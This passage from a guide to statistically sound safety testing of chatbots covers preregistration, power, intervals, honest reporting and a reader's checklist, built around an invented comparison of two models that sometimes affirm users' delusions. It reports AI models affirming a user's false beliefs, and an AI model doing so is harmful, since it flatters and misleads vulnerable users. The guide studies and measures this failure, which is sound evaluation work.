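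Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that presented new tests for language models at leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Researchers define harmlessness, for example, in different ways.

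The 16% figure may not describe safety comparisons today. Only 8.1% of the papers were about alignment, and the review left out tests that companies release without peer review. Judging the papers was also difficult. When a second reviewer read a random sample of 46, the reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. Bean and colleagues recommend that every report give its sample size, justify its statistical power, include an uncertainty estimate for each main score and analyse the models' errors.

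The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents on the subject in early 2026. One of them, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it on 30 January and took comments until 31 March.

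NIST AI 800-3 is about statistical models. NIST's *New Report* explains that a score can describe performance on the fixed questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) or on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals because its estimate also depends on which questions the testers included. NIST analysed results from 22 models on three public tests and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A report therefore has to state which accuracy it compares.

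In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, issued joint guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It has useful advice on planning and record-keeping, but it mainly covers what models can do. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, tests that try to get past safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Most of the comparisons in the earlier sections fall into at least one of these categories, so safety testers have to adapt the advice themselves.

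### Before the first run

Writing down the plan before collecting data is called preregistration. The International Network considers it best practice, and recommends that testers also draft the report of results before they start working with the model. For the invented comparison of models A and B, the plan could look like this:

| Decision | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model B affirms delusions more often than model A in conversations similar to our scripts |
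| Failure | The model affirms the user's false belief as fact at any point; six borderline replies with verdicts are attached |
| Scenarios | 40 different stories, the same for both models |
| Number of runs | One per story and model, 80 in total |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 80 complete runs, with no comparison of results before then; repeat a run only if a technical fault cuts it off |
| Main comparison | Failures by A and B on the same scripts, with McNemar's exact test |
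| Smallest difference that matters | 15 percentage points |

The last row would show her that the test is too small. Forty runs per model give only 37% power to detect a difference between rates of 7.5% and 22.5%, and using the same scripts may not raise it much. She can write more stories or plan a weaker claim. Kaur recommends this order because the number of runs limits what a tester may claim, and the tester can calculate that limit in advance.

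The plan also separates the main comparison from anything she notices later. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how settings such as web search affect models' answers, shows a good way to report both. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple testing across all its primary tests and labels the others exploratory. This correction limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It is less strict than Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false finding.

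As in adaptive tests, the scenarios used to adjust prompts have to be separate from those used for the final result. The International Network suggests, as a rough starting point, using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final test. That works for a test with thousands of questions, but with 40 stories it would leave only 8 to 12 for the final test. Even if a model passed all of them, its failure rate could be as high as 31% with 8 stories or 22% with 12. An even split is better for a small comparison.

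Publishing the full plan in advance could let developers train their models on the scenarios. The tester can instead give the plan to an outside party or publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the scenarios from the code, but changing even one word of the plan would change the code, so readers can later confirm that she followed the original.

### What to publish afterwards

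After the test, she fills in the results. Suppose both models failed on one script, only A failed on two others, and only B failed on eight. The details of the judging, dates and funding are also invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | A failed in 3 of 40 runs and B in 9 of 40; both failed on 1 script, only A on 2, only B on 8 |
| Failure rates | A 7.5% (95% interval 2.6% to 19.9%), B 22.5% (12.3% to 37.5%) |
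| Difference | 15 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 31), p = 11% |
| Scenarios and repeats | 40 scenarios, no repeats |
| Attempt budget | One attempt per scenario, 12 fixed messages, no restarts |
| Judging | Two people who did not know the model; they agreed on 76 of 80 transcripts, and a third decided the other 4 |
| Models and settings | Exact version names, API access, provider, temperature, reasoning effort, hidden instructions, safeguards left on |
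| Dates | 2 to 6 November, alternating between the models |
| Excluded runs | Two runs of A that a server error cut off; repeated as planned |
| Funding and interests | A mental health charity paid; neither developer chose scenarios or saw results early |
| Transcripts | All 80 published, with the verdicts |

Anthropic recommends publishing the correlation between two models' scores along with the difference between them and its standard error. On popular tests of ability, it found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models. For A and B the correlation is only 0.07, so using the same scripts barely improved the precision of the comparison.

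The record should name the provider because several companies may host the same open-weight model, and some may store its parameters at lower precision to save memory. The International Network warns that such differences can change a model's behaviour without being obvious in the overall score. It also recommends keeping the judge's logs and marking which runs were for debugging and which were final. Without those marks, a tester could later count a lucky debugging run as a final result.

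Excluded runs can change a comparison a lot when there are few failures. If the tester had dropped the two interrupted runs without repeating them, a reader could test the result by counting both as failures. A would then have 5 failures instead of 3, and B's count would be 1.8 times A's instead of three times.

Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish because they contain usable instructions for an attack or show how to get past a safeguard. The tester can still publish a table with one row per run, giving the scenario's number, the model and the verdict. Readers can use the table to check the counts, the pairing and the effect of repeated scenarios, and it doesn't help an attacker. An outside expert can privately check a sample of the verdicts against the transcripts.

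### The same result written twice

A headline about this comparison might read:

> Model B three times as likely to fail as model A

The arithmetic is correct, since 22.5% is three times 7.5%. But a standard 95% interval for this ratio, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 0.9 to 10, so Model B could fail slightly less often than Model A or about ten times as often. The headline also omits the kind of failure the tester counted, so readers may assume the claim applies to everything they use a chatbot for.

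Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that a headline like this runs together. "B failed in 9 of 40 runs and A in 3 of 40" is descriptive and certainly true if the judge was right. "B fails more often in conversations of this kind" is inferential, because it goes beyond the runs in the test. "A is safer" is evaluative, and it also requires an argument that this failure is a good measure of safety. A report should make clear when it moves from one kind to the next. The data support a version like this:

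> We ran 40 scripted conversations with each model, in which a user described a delusion. Model A affirmed the delusion in 3 and model B in 9. The difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 31) suggests that B fails more often in such conversations, but chance could also explain it (p = 11%). We wrote the scripts to be difficult, so these rates do not apply to everyday use. We tested only one model from each developer, so we draw no conclusion about the companies.

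An editor who needs a short headline could use "Small test hints that model A handles delusions better than model B". It is almost as short as the original, and a second test is much less likely to prove it wrong.

### Sentences for four outcomes

When a test shows only that a failure is possible, the report shouldn't include a rate or a comparison:

> Model A can affirm a user's delusion, as the attached transcript shows. We did not measure how often this happens, and other models may do the same.

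Sometimes a difference is probably real but its size is unknown. If A had failed in 2 of 40 runs and B in 10, the tester could write:

> Model B probably fails more often than model A in conversations of this kind (10 of 40 runs against 2 of 40, p = 2.5%). The difference could be as small as 4 percentage points or as large as 36, and small tests that find a difference tend to overstate it.

The third outcome is that the test detects no difference. The report should then make clear what the test could have missed. If both models had failed in 6 of 40 runs:

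> We did not detect a difference, but the test was too small to show that the models are equally safe. Either model's failure rate could be up to 16 percentage points higher than the other's. If the true rates were 7.5% and 22.5%, a test of this size would miss the difference about six times out of ten.

A test of several models may establish an order only between tiers. The CUNY and King's College study of delusional users had this outcome, and a fair summary would be:

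> With this one simulated user, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had lower risk scores than Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. The results do not establish an order within either group.

The models within each tier appear in alphabetical order here, because listing them by score would suggest a ranking that the data don't support.

### Words or numbers

People interpret words such as "probably" differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, tries to prevent this by giving such words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. But the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that many readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, so it helps to print the number beside the word.

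Even with a fixed scale, the same 80 conversations could support different phrases for A and B, because the probability that B fails more often depends on the prior. It was 97% ("very likely") under the neutral prior and 50% ("about as likely as not") under the prior that gave identical rates a 50% chance.

A good compromise is to give numbers for the uncertainty that the calculation covers, stating the prior with any probability, and to use words for doubts it leaves out, such as whether the stories resemble real conversations. "We are 97% sure that B is less safe" would be wrong even under the neutral prior, because the 97% doesn't account for a biased judge or unrepresentative stories.

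### When a decision can't wait

If a helpline has to choose between A and B tonight and they cost the same, it should choose A. The evidence is weak, but it favours A under either prior, and no evidence favours B. If the helpline required statistical significance, it would have to choose at random.

If the helpline already uses B, the manager has to weigh the benefit of switching against the disruption and expense. In 1,000 conversations like those in the test, switching would prevent about 140 failures on average under the neutral prior, and about 75 under a prior that gives a 50% chance that the models are identical. She also needs to estimate how often the helpline has such conversations, since 1,000 of them could take a week or ten years.

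Waiting for significance can delay a warning. If B's true failure rate is three times A's, a tester who publishes only significant results from 40 runs per model will publish nothing in about 63% of tests. Expanding the test to 100 stories would take another 110 hours if each story takes 90 minutes to write and each run takes 10 minutes, and people would keep using B in the meantime. Kaur points out that in early drug approvals, the absence of observed harm in small trials was taken as evidence of safety, and that thalidomide was among the failures that followed. A tester who ignores every non-significant sign of harm makes the same mistake.

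Publishing a ranking too early also causes harm. If two models truly fail in 10% and 15% of runs, the safer one will have more failures in about one in five tests with 40 runs each. A buyer who trusts such a ranking may pay to switch to the less safe model and be locked into a contract before anyone repeats the test. Regulators can be misled too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* notes that the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Non-technical readers are the least likely to notice that an interval is missing. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to take these readers into account, because test results increasingly influence certification and insurance.

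A warning should need less evidence than a ranking. If a tester finds a serious failure and has confirmed the transcript, she should tell the developer and publish what she safely can, whatever the p-value of any comparison. She should wait for stronger evidence before putting models in order. If someone has to choose between them now, she can give advice and describe the evidence for it separately:

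> For this helpline we would choose model A today, but the evidence is weak. We will test both models on 100 new scripts by the end of March and withdraw this advice if the difference disappears.

The follow-up needs its own plan and its own result, and she shouldn't add its runs to the first 40.

### A checklist for readers

A reader needs answers to almost all the questions on the list before accepting that one model is safer than another. To accept only that a failure is possible, the reader mainly needs to know what counted as a failure, whether the judge was right and which system produced the transcript.

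| Question | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| What counted as a failure? | The report uses a word such as "unsafe" without a definition or an example of a borderline reply |
| How many failures were there, and in how many runs? | The report gives only percentages, or percentages that the stated number of runs can't produce |
| How many different scenarios were there? | A total in the hundreds counts replies or repeats, and the number of scenarios is missing |
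| Did every model get the same test? | The scenarios, dates or number of attempts differ, or the budget is "up to" some number |
| When did testing stop? | The models have different numbers of runs without a reason, or each series ends with a failure |
| How uncertain is the difference? | There is no interval for it, or the report treats "no significant difference" as proof of equal safety |
| How many comparisons did the tester make? | The report highlights one behaviour or pair of models and doesn't mention how many others it examined |
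| How accurate was the judge on each model? | The report gives one overall agreement rate, or the only judge is one of the models under test |
| Which system did the tester use? | The report gives only a product name such as "ChatGPT", without a version, date or safeguard settings |
| Who chose the scenarios and paid for the test? | A developer's own model wins on that developer's test, or the tester picked scenarios that a rival had already failed |
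| Does the conclusion match what was tested? | The headline names companies, but the table has one model from each |

A reader can check a published percentage against the number of runs. A failure rate of exactly 22.5% requires at least 40 runs. If a report claims 22.5% from 30 runs, either one of those numbers is wrong or the tester counted something other than runs. The reader can ask the tester for the table with one row per run. Sending it takes a few minutes if she has kept proper records.
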